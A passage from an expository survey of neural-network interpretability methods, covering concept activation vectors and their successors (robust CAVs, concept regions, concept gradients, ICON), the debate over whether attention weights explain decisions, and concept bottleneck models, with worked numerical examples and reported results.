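where everything else in the images stays the same. In their example, cars and bicycles often appear in the same street photos. If a network's average output for "bicycle" is 0.90 with the cars and 0.89 after someone has edited them out, the effect of cars is 0.01, however strongly the two correlate. Because this is an average, it can hide reliance. A concept that raises the output for half the photos and lowers it equally for the other half has an effect of zero.

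The edit is harder to make in photos than in computer-drawn bars, whose colour a researcher can change exactly. To test whether a network relies on sex when it labels someone a doctor, a researcher would ideally replace every male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a generative network that learns to produce images for a given concept value. They generate two images that differ only in that value and compare the classifier's outputs. But the generative network learns from the same photos as the classifier and may learn the same correlations, so that a request for a bicycle also produces a car. Some concepts also exclude each other, so a researcher cannot change one without changing the others.

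*OCCAM* (2026) uses a cruder edit. It removes the image region that contains a concept and measures the drop in the predicted class's logit, on 15,380 images for each network. It also checks that the edited images as a set remain similar to the originals, to rule out damage to the picture as the cause of the drop. Deletion, like a saliency map, can't separate a zebra's stripes from the rest of its flank.

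An edited image may also be unlike anything in the training data. ROAR, an earlier test discussed in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), deals with this by retraining the network on inputs with the content removed. But retraining produces a different network, and the original may have relied on something else. The 2026 study, which covers networks that flag unusual events in video, instead regenerates the input using a generator trained without reference to these detectors, so researchers can run several detectors on the same edited videos and compare the results.

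### When a tiny step misleads

Editing pictures also provides a way to test concept vectors. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on pictures of lymph-node tissue after raising the contrast of all the cancerous samples. They then changed the contrast of each test picture by 3 per cent and recorded how much the prediction changed. A good measure of sensitivity should rank the pictures in the same order as these changes in prediction. TCAV's sensitivities ordered 45 per cent of pairs correctly, which is no better than chance.

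Their alternative, the robust CAV, keeps the concept vector but replaces the gradient with a step of fixed length:

sensitivity = p(a + αv) − p(a)

where *a* is the activation, v the CAV scaled to length one, α the step length (10 in their experiments) and p the probability that the network gives the class. This ordered 92 per cent of pairs correctly.

A longer step can reveal an effect that the gradient misses. Suppose the zebra logit is zero until a stripe value s reaches 0.5, and is s − 0.5 above that. For a photo with s = 0.4, the gradient is zero, but a step of 0.5 raises the logit to 0.4. When the logit has reached its ceiling, as in the earlier example where stripes or horse shape was enough, even a long step towards more stripes changes nothing, so the analyst has to step towards fewer stripes.

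Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to the gradient, but their figures make this doubtful. When they shortened the step from 10 to 0.1, the average effect fell a hundredfold, as it would if the network responded almost linearly. Their method still ordered 81 per cent of pairs correctly. Much of its advantage may come from measuring the probability, which also depends on the other classes, whereas TCAV measures the logit. The choice of layer also mattered: in three other layers, TCAV ordered 68 to 70 per cent of pairs correctly and robust CAVs 83 to 91 per cent.

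In the experiment with apparently irrelevant textures and the great white shark, Pfau and colleagues also separated the effects of the step and the permutation test. The table shows the share of false positives before correction for multiple tests.

| | t-test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV's gradient | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed step | 93% | 13% |

Neither change is enough alone. The permutation test is easier to add to existing software, but an analyst who uses only that test may still get many false positives.

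A long step risks reaching activations that no real photo produces. Madsen and colleagues accept edits to a concept's internal value only within the range seen on real inputs. Robust CAVs also assume that a concept changes the activations in the same direction for every image. This roughly held for contrast, but not for textures on clothing. In a second test, Pfau and colleagues gradually replaced one texture with another on pictures of clothes. Their method ordered only 64 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 53 per cent for TCAV. By their measure, a single vector could reproduce at most 44 per cent of the changes these edits made to the activations.

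### When a concept is not a single direction

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain how a network can represent stripes without having a direction for them. For example, a layer with two activations might put zebras near (1, 1), tigers near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). The network can classify all four animals because a straight line can separate any one of them from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no vector.

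Crabbé and van der Schaar look for a region instead. They use a similarity function, or kernel, that is large for two nearby activations and small for distant ones, and define the concept density at an activation as

density = average similarity to the concept examples − average similarity to the other examples

In the example, this value is positive around zebras and tigers and negative around lions and cows. In practice, "Concept Activation Regions" fits a support vector machine with such a kernel, which marks out a similar region from fewer stored examples. The paper's score for a class, TCAR, is the share of that class's inputs whose activations lie inside the region.

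They tested TCAR on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, and compared each method's scores with the share of the class that shows the concept according to human labels. The correlation was 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. This comparison favours TCAR because a method does well by detecting which concepts are present, whether or not the network uses them. A network that represents stripes in a layer but ignores them could have a TCAR score of 1 for zebras, and a TCAV score of 0 would then describe its decision better.

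The same caution applies to their medical example. They trained a small network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, and classifiers could recover the patient's cancer grade from one of its layers with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the network had discovered the doctors' grading system. But the grade can be worked out from two scores among the network's inputs, so a layer that merely preserved those scores could give the same result.

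*Concept gradients* keep TCAV's interest in sensitivity and drop the fixed direction. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the concept, which gives a curved function g in place of a linear classifier. The sensitivity of the class output f to the concept is then

concept gradient = (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²

With a single activation x, the concept gradient follows from the ordinary chain rule. It is the slope of the output with respect to x divided by the slope of the concept with respect to x. Suppose the concept is c = x² and the output is y = 3x², so that y = 3c. At x = 2 the output slope is 12 and the concept slope is 4, and at x = −2 they are −12 and −4. The concept gradient is 3 at both points, which is correct. A CAV that points towards larger x would give a sensitivity of 12 at x = 2 and −12 at x = −2.

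On a synthetic problem with wave-shaped concepts and a known answer, concept gradients had about a tenth of the squared error of the best CAV. Bai and colleagues also ranked 112 attributes by importance for each photo of a bird and counted how many of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30. For one network, the share was 98 per cent with concept gradients and 73 per cent with TCAV, although the paper's introduction puts the improvement at only 6 per cent. Like the test of concept regions, this test rewards a method for finding attributes that are present.

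That standard also affected Bai and colleagues' choice between treating each concept separately and treating all of them jointly. If y = x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁, the separate gradients are 1 and about 1.09. The joint gradients are −9 and 10, because raising c₀ by 1 with c₁ fixed requires lowering x₁ by 10. On the bird photos, the joint version put only 31 per cent of the labelled attributes in the top 30, so they recommend the separate version as closer to human judgement. However, the separate version leaves correlated concepts mixed together, and agreement with human judgement tests an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the network.

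### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues built ICON to deal with correlated concepts by assessing all the listed concepts together. They object that probes and CAVs test only whether a concept can be read from the network's activations. This is fair for probes, but TCAV also measures how sensitive the network's output is to the concept.

ICON needs an auditing dataset, a set of inputs that were not in the training data and that carry labels for every concept on a list. The outcome, such as the diagnosis, joins the list as one more variable. For each layer, the calculation has four steps:

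1. Partial least squares, a statistical technique, finds a weighted mix of concepts and a weighted mix of activations that vary together as strongly as possible.
2. The method subtracts what this pair accounts for and looks for the next pair. It stops when a new pair adds less than 1 per cent of the shared variation.
3. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by the size of their weights. The top concept receives all the variation in the activation mix that it can explain, and each later concept receives only what it adds to those above it.
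4. It adds up each concept's shares over all the pairs. These shares and the unexplained remainder sum to one.

Suppose a patient's sex influences a mix of activations and explains 50 per cent of the variation in that mix. Income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex but no influence of its own. Taken alone, income would appear to explain 18 per cent of the variation. If sex ranks first, ICON attributes 50 per cent to sex and none to income.

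#### The simulation

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small computer-generated images with a list of 100 concepts. Thirteen affected only the image, and two affected both the image and the outcome. For these 15, true importance was the share of a layer's variance that comes from varying the concept alone. The other 85 did not influence the image, so their true importance was zero. Of these, 60 were only correlated with a concept that did influence it, 22 were unrelated to everything, and three affected only the outcome.

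They trained 90 networks and gave every method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The alternatives were four standard regression measures, linear probes, and TCAV with two kinds of vector (classifier weights and difference of means). An error of 0 means a method recovered the true importances exactly, and 1 means complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|
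| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| The logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

False positives explain much of the difference. As the correlation between a useless concept and a real one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the useless concept grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON assigned to it hardly changed. ICON's error also levelled off at about 250 images, whereas the closest alternative, which counts only the variation that no other concept can explain, needed about 5,000. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and TCAV, whose scores were not meant to be shares of variance.

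A concept can account for a large share of the importance in a hidden layer even if the network does not rely on it for its prediction. Two layers before the logit, things that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the prediction accounted for 72 to 84 per cent of the true importance, compared with 1 to 2 per cent at the logit. An analyst therefore has to follow a concept to the logit to see whether it remains important. There, ordinary regression was slightly more accurate than ICON.

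#### Artifacts the network had never seen

In a test on real photos, Rane and colleagues inserted a circular microscope border into pictures of skin lesions. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma pictures with the border from 0 to 90 per cent. The border's importance at the logits, as measured by ICON, rose from about 0 to 43 per cent of the total for all listed concepts and diagnoses.

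The harder test audited the network trained without the border, using datasets in which the correlation between the border and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the border less than 1 per cent in the last two layers on every dataset. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation to as much as 12 per cent, and both kinds of CAV score stayed high. In a similar test with a date stamp absent from every network's training data, ICON again stayed below 1 per cent. Difference-of-means CAVs gave the stamp about 9 per cent, and classifier CAVs gave it between 0.5 and 11 per cent.

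The network cannot have learned that the border indicates melanoma, so the probes and CAVs probably reflected the auditing data. The claim that the border has no effect is an assumption, since a network can react to something unfamiliar. Comparing the logits for clean pictures before and after pasting in the border would test this. The percentages also leave out the unexplained variance, which was about 80 per cent or more of the total in every hidden layer of the two networks for which Rane and colleagues broke down the variance.

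#### Brain scans

Rane and colleagues did not know which concepts the networks used in two studies of brain scans, so they checked ICON's results in other ways. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60 per cent accuracy. ICON indicated that the network's output depended mainly on sex, while a probe also pointed to several health-related concepts. A network trained on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking reached only 53 per cent, close to chance.

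The other network estimated a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77 per cent of the variation in the network's output to age and left 22 per cent unexplained. The probe also ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highly. Rane and colleagues then drew test groups in which a concept no longer correlated with age. For the six concepts they could test this way, including sex and reaction time, the network's error changed by less than a tenth of a year. A more sensitive statistical test found that the network depended slightly on three concepts, the three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

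#### Where ICON can go wrong

ICON is linear, like a CAV, so if a layer encoded stripes in the arrangement of zebras, tigers, lions and cows described above, ICON would miss them and count them as unexplained.

ICON's rule for shared variation prevents false alarms but can miss a real shortcut. Suppose a ruler appears in nearly every melanoma photo and a network relies on the ruler. The ruler and the diagnosis then explain almost the same variation. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, ICON attributes nearly all of that variation to the diagnosis, and the network appears to have learned the disease.

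Someone can also manipulate concept scores by making small changes to the images used to compute them, so an auditor should control where those images come from. Rane and colleagues recommend using ICON to choose which concepts to investigate, then running a targeted test of each. To test the ruler, an auditor could erase it from melanoma photos, add it to photos of harmless moles, and check whether the logit changes.

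## Designing attention so that its weights explain the decision

An attention layer computes a weight for each word of a text, or each patch of an image, as part of every prediction. These weights seem to make it unnecessary to run a separate experiment for each concept, such as erasing a ruler from a photo to see whether the logit changes. Researchers often display the weights as a heat map and treat the words or patches with the highest weights as the reasons for the decision.

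### Attention as a weighted average

Suppose a network has to decide whether a film review is positive. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, h₁ to h_T. The attention layer scores each list by comparing it with a query, another list of numbers that represents what the network is looking for. Softmax turns the scores into weights α₁ to α_T, which are positive and add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average

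c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied classifiers in which a single linear layer, with weights θ, follows the average. The logit is then

logit = α₁(θ·h₁) + α₂(θ·h₂) + … + α_T(θ·h_T)

Attention weights look like reasons because each word has one and the network uses them to compute the answer. They also tend to be high where people would expect. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, examined a network that captions photos and had never been given the positions of objects. When it produced a word such as "dog", they compared the 20 most heavily weighted of the photo's 196 patches with the box that people had drawn around the dog. The average cosine similarity was 0.43, versus 0.24 for 20 random patches.

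*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a method intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. Attention weights are on that path, but changing them may not change the output much.

A word's contribution to the logit is its attention weight times its value of θ·h, so a large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Suppose three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values of θ·h are 0.1, −3 and 1. They contribute 0.06, −0.9 and 0.1, so the word with the largest weight has the smallest effect. If all three values are −2, the logit is −2 whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to 1. This can happen when the encoder has already spread the review's overall sentiment to every word's list of numbers, h.

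### Setting small weights to zero

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a long review has hundreds of small weights that a heat map hides but the network still uses. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced it with a function that returns the weights closest to the scores, among all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. To compute these weights, sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

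weight = max(0, score − τ)

If three words have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, keeping all three would require τ = (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.3, which is above the third score, so the third word drops out. With two words, τ = (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

When the third weight is zero, h₃ contributes nothing to the average. The third word may still affect the output, because the encoder can copy information about it into h₁ and h₂. On a task with pairs of sentences, Martins and Astudillo's network performed about as well with sparsemax as with softmax, and sparsemax gave nonzero weight to fewer words.

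### Weights over phrases and parse trees

Ordinary attention treats the choice of each word separately. In *Structured Attention Networks*, Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017) let the layer choose whole structures, such as a run of neighbouring words. Each word is either selected or not, and the layer scores both single words and pairs of neighbours. A word's weight is its marginal probability, which is the total probability of all selections that include it.

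If two words score 1 and 0 and pairs have no scores, the words' selection probabilities are 0.73 and 0.50. Adding a bonus of 1 whenever both words are selected or both are left out gives the four possible selections (neither word, only the first, only the second, both) total scores of 1, 1, 0 and 2. Softmax over these totals raises the second word's marginal probability to 0.61, because the first word is likely to be selected. A standard algorithm computes such marginals without listing every selection, in time proportional to the length of the text. Another version uses parse trees, and each weight is the probability that one word is the grammatical parent of another.

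These layers helped most where structure mattered. When rewriting arithmetic formulas with brackets nested four deep, the network with tree-structured attention produced 64.5 per cent of the output before its first mistake, compared with 23.3 per cent with ordinary attention. In translation from Japanese characters to English, structured attention raised the quality score from 12.6 to 14.6. Kim, Denton and colleagues had to rescale the marginals to keep the translation network's training stable, so its attention weights were no longer true probabilities.

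The question-answering experiment by Kim, Denton and colleagues provides better evidence about explanations, because the dataset specifies which facts each answer requires. Structured attention selected exactly the right chain of facts 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.6 per cent for ordinary attention, but both networks answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly. On one set of deduction questions, both answered everything correctly, although the structured network selected the right facts 90 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 59 per cent. The researchers explain that a network can often answer correctly after finding only the first or last fact.

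### Attention over named concepts

Like a saliency map, a heat map of patches doesn't show what the network found in the bright patch. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, therefore let the patches of a picture attend to a list of named concepts. Each patch divides a total weight of one among the concepts, and averaging over the patches gives each concept c a relevance γ_c. The logit for class i is

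logit for i = γ₁β₁ᵢ + γ₂β₂ᵢ + … + γ_Cβ_Cᵢ

The numbers β are the same for every picture, so a concept's contribution is exactly γ_cβ_cᵢ. This avoids the problem in the film-review example, where the weights multiply values that change with the input.

Nothing in this formula makes the "black wing" weight respond to black wings. Rigotti and colleagues achieve this with labels, by adding a training penalty

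λ‖A − H‖²

where A contains the weights between patches and concepts, H contains the weights an expert would want, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with these labels raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 76.9 to 88.0 per cent according to the paper's table, although its text gives the gain as 8.2 per cent. On a set of everyday objects, accuracy stayed between 60 and 62 per cent for every λ, while the error in the concept weights fell from 0.246 to 0.060.

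Concept weights can help diagnose mistakes. One network for classifying handwritten digits as odd or even labeled an 8 as odd. Its largest weight was on the concept "9", and the digit looked rather like a 9.

Rigotti and colleagues prove that setting a concept's relevance to zero always lowers the probability of the class that the concept favours most. The proof is correct but covers an artificial change, because the relevances add up to one and the network can't remove one without increasing others. Suppose stripes and mane each have a relevance of 0.5, their β values for "zebra" are 1 and 5, and all other classes have logits of 0. The zebra logit is 3. Setting the relevance of stripes to zero lowers it to 2.5, as the proof requires. But if the freed weight goes to the mane, the logit rises to 5. Removing real stripes from a photo could have either effect. The image network that produces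 the patches may also have mixed information between them, so a weight on one patch doesn't prove that the concept is in that patch.

Hong et al. (2024), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, report higher accuracy and more consistent explanations with a later design of this kind.

### Different weights, nearly the same prediction

Most attention layers have no such constraints. Jain and Wallace tested ordinary attention layers on text classification, question answering and tasks that involve pairs of sentences. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions, so the list of numbers representing each word can contain information about all the others.

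Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output after deleting the word. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For film reviews encoded with an LSTM, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with deletion. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65. These results count against the claim that attention ranks words by importance, at least when it is applied after an LSTM. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients and deletion aren't definitive measures of importance either, but the two usually agreed with each other much better than with attention.

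In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace then kept the encoder fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the network gave a 0.01 probability of a positive review. An optimiser found weights that emphasised "was" instead, which gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find very different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

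This second experiment tests whether a prediction depends on one particular set of attention weights. For many texts, the network would have made the same prediction if it had attended to other words, so a reader who sees "waste" highlighted may wrongly conclude that the prediction depended on attending to that word. But when the network predicted diabetes from a hospital record, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

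### Removing the weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing only whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's inputs by importance. They did not examine how the encoder had changed the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

Removing the input with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these networks typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

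They next removed inputs one after another, in ranked order, until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often needed fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In many networks, the decision didn't change until most of the inputs were gone, so even a correct ranking would have given a long explanation.

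The encoder again made a large difference. Networks with an LSTM-like encoder needed the most attention weights removed before their decisions changed, followed by those whose encoder used only neighbouring words, and then those without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions, which would also explain why Jain and Wallace could change the weights so much with little effect on the output.

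### Four tests of whether the weights mean anything

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text without requiring that an attention layer could produce them. A review with 179 words has 179 weights and only one output number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave that number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also regard attention as offering one explanation of a decision that may have several.

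Their first test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the network. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell by less than 0.01, so attention contributed little. On the diabetes data, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news texts from further tests.

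The second test retrains the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights normally vary. They were surprisingly stable for short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights on those patients' records less remarkable.

The third test imposed fixed weights on a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify informative words, this network should do well. The table gives its F1 scores.

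| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from the adversary below | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful to the simple network than the weights it learned itself, which refutes the idea that attention weights are arbitrary. But this doesn't show that the LSTM based its own decision on the highlighted words, because weights can identify informative words while the encoder carries the same information in another way.

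The fourth test trains a second network, the adversary, to match the first network's predictions with attention weights that are as different as possible. This answers the objection about choosing separate weights for each text. Such adversaries were harder to find than Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, but they exist. On full film reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network, though its weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence reduced the F1 score to 0.690.

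Wiegreffe and Pinter cite the last row of the table as a reason not to treat the adversary's weights as an equally good explanation. On film reviews, those weights were a worse guide than equal weights. The adversary still classified the reviews accurately, so it must have obtained the information despite its weights, most likely because the encoder had moved it to other positions. Its attention map would mislead anyone who wanted to know which words mattered. Ordinary training evidently tends to put weight on informative words, but the design does not guarantee this.

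### Accurate networks that attend to the wrong segment

Nobody knows for certain which words in real text should determine the answer, so Pandey and colleagues built a task, selective dependence classification, in which the answer depends on one known segment. In the photo version, each input is a mosaic of nine small pictures. One shows a car, plane or bird and determines the label, while the other eight show things such as frogs and ships. The network receives the label but not the position of the relevant picture. A focus network scores each picture, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classifier gets only the weighted average.

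They measured how often the relevant picture had the highest score and called this a measure of interpretability. On simpler artificial data with points in a plane, they found three ways for a network to reach 100 per cent accuracy with only about 70 per cent correct focus:

- The focus network treats one class as background. It attends to the relevant segment for classes 1 and 3 and to a background segment for class 2, and the classifier learns that background means class 2.
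- The focus network is too simple to separate relevant segments from background, and the classifier learns to compensate for its errors.
- The classifier is powerful enough to work from a nearly equal average of all segments, so training never has to improve the focus.

In the first case, the weights show which segment the classifier received, but they would still mislead a reader because the map for class 2 highlights something unrelated to the label.

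Jain and Wallace suggested sparse attention as a possible remedy, and Pandey and colleagues tested it on the mosaics. They averaged either the raw pictures or the output of the focus network's sixth layer. Besides sparsemax, they tried hard attention, which passes on a single picture, and spherical softmax, which squares the scores and divides each square by the sum of the squares.

| Weights | Raw pictures: accuracy | Raw pictures: correct focus | Sixth layer: accuracy | Sixth layer: correct focus |
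|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with a penalty for spread-out weights | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

Sparsemax corrected more than half of the focus errors when the network averaged raw images, but none when it averaged the sixth layer's outputs. It also didn't help on a separate artificial dataset, where hard attention reached 97 per cent accuracy with only 12 per cent correct focus.

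The improvement may not have come from sparsity. Spherical softmax had the best focus at the sixth layer, yet it gave noticeable weight to about as many pictures as ordinary softmax did (4.8 and 4.7 on average). Penalizing spread-out weights made them sparser but didn't improve the focus. A sparse map is easier to read, but it can concentrate its weight on the wrong inputs.

### Attention in transformers with many layers

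The 2019 experiments mostly used one attention layer on top of an encoder. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, stack many attention layers, and each one mixes information between positions. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "waste" may contain more information about the rest of the sentence than about "waste". *LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues that interpreting an attention map requires assuming that each position still stands for its original word, and that this assumption isn't defensible in the inner layers. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 perspective on how transformers fail, adds that the weights become more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes predictions harder to trace back to particular words.

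Attention rollout is meant to undo the mixing by multiplying the layers' weights together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the weights for each layer as (A + I)/2, where A is the table of attention weights and I stands for the part of each vector that stays in place. Suppose that in the first layer position 2 gives 0.9 of its attention to word 1 and 0.1 to itself, while the other positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, position 3 gives 0.8 to position 2 and 0.2 to itself. The second layer's map shows no weight on word 1 for position 3, but rollout gives position 3 shares of 0.18 from word 1, 0.22 from word 2 and 0.60 from word 3. By this measure, word 1 matters almost as much as word 2.

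Rollout still assumes that vectors mix in proportion to their weights, and ignores how long the vectors are and what the layers between attention steps do to them. As in the film-review example, the weight is only part of a contribution, which also depends on the vector it multiplies. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a measure that also uses the length and direction of the vectors. In tests that removed words from mathematical problems, this measure predicted the damage to language models' predictions better than raw attention did, for every model and every share of words removed.

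*ConceptAttention* (2025), a method for image generators, also uses more than the attention weights. The user names concepts, such as "cat" or "sky", and the method locates each one in the image by comparing its vector with those of the image patches after the attention step. The resulting map shows where the cat is but doesn't explain why the generator drew it.

### Tests to demand before accepting an attention map

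Anyone who presents an attention map as a reason should report how accurate the network is with equal attention weights. If accuracy hardly falls, the map can explain little of the network's performance. They should also include maps from several training runs, because a word that is highlighted in one run but not the next is weak support for a general claim about the task.

The attention map should also predict the effect of removing words. *Contribution Weights* tests this with two standard measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes after masking the most important words, and should be large. Sufficiency is how much it changes after masking the least important words, and should be small. The test should compare attention with both random removal and a gradient ranking, because attention beat random removal in Serrano and Smith's tests but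 often lost to the gradient.

Removing words in only one way isn't enough to test whether an explanation is faithful. *ICE* (2026) compared attention and gradient explanations in seven language models and found that whether an explanation was judged faithful depended on the kind of intervention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions also vary between tasks and models, so a good result for one language model may not carry over to another.

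Testing a claim about attention itself, and not just about the highlighted words, requires changing the attention weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for language models, which is to confirm that the intervention has moved 16 to 24 per cent of the attention and then check whether the output changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, an unchanged output could mean that the intervention had failed to move the attention.

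Finally, the test should also change the original input. Deleting a word from the text removes it everywhere, whereas setting a weight to zero in a deep layer removes a position that may combine information from many words. For tasks where the relevant segment is known, as in the mosaics, the report should give the share of correct focus for each class, because an average of 67 per cent can hide a class for which the map is always wrong.

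## Building a concept bottleneck model

Even an attention map that passes all these tests doesn't identify what the network detected in the highlighted words or patches. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from the values of named concepts. For a bird photo, the concepts might be "striped chest", "crested head" and "white throat", and anything else in the photo could affect the predicted species only by changing their values.

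### Two networks in a row

Koh and colleagues write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into k concept values and f turns these values into the prediction ŷ. In practice g is a deep network, as opaque as any other. f is much smaller, often a single weighted sum, and it is the only part that a person can read.

Each training example has an input x, an answer y and a list c of k concept labels. To convert an existing network, an engineer resizes one layer so that it has k outputs and adds a penalty for differences between these outputs and c. The trained model needs only x. There are three ways to train it. Below, L_Y is the penalty for a wrong answer and L_C the penalty for wrong concept values, both summed over the training examples.

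- Independent training chooses g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, chooses f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). f therefore learns from the true concept labels, although in use it receives the values that g predicts.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both parts together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

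If g often gets throat colour wrong, sequential training can compensate by giving "white throat" a small weight in f. Independent training can't, because it trains f without g's predictions. Joint training can also change what the "white throat" value encodes if that improves the final prediction. The constant λ limits this change. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model.

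### Correcting one concept

Suppose g gives a photo the values 0.1 for "striped chest", 0.8 for "crested head" and 0.7 for "white throat". For one species, f has the weights 3, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5:

logit = 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.65

The initial logit of −0.65 gives a probability of 0.34. A birdwatcher who can make out faint stripes changes the first concept value from 0.1 to 1. The logit becomes 3 − 0.8 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 2.05, and the probability rises to 0.89. Anyone with the weights could have predicted that the logit would increase by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7.

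An ordinary network with a probe attached doesn't allow this. As Koh and colleagues point out, even if a probe can recover a concept from the activations, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes.

The correction changes a number inside the model and doesn't show cause and effect in the world. Correcting a model's value for "swelling" can improve its arthritis grade even if swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it.

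In sequential and joint classifiers, Koh and colleagues pass concept logits to f instead of probabilities. This complicates corrections because a probability of 1 would need an infinite logit, so they set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its training logits and an absent one to the 5th. Passing probabilities made corrections work better in a joint bird model but raised its error before any correction from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

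A concept value of zero is also ambiguous. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) note in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 bottleneck models, that a zero can mean weak evidence for a concept, firm evidence against it, or no information. A birdwatcher who can't see a bird's chest should therefore leave the chest's value unchanged rather than set it to zero.

### Knee X-rays and birds

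Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading knee arthritis from 0 to 3 using X-rays, with 36,369 examples and ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photos, with 112 attributes as concepts. Because the attribute labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced each bird's labels with the majority vote for its species. For example, if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings.

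The table gives the errors on new examples. Knee errors are root mean square errors, and bird errors are the share of species or attributes predicted incorrectly. For the ordinary network, the concept errors come from linear probes.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
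| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
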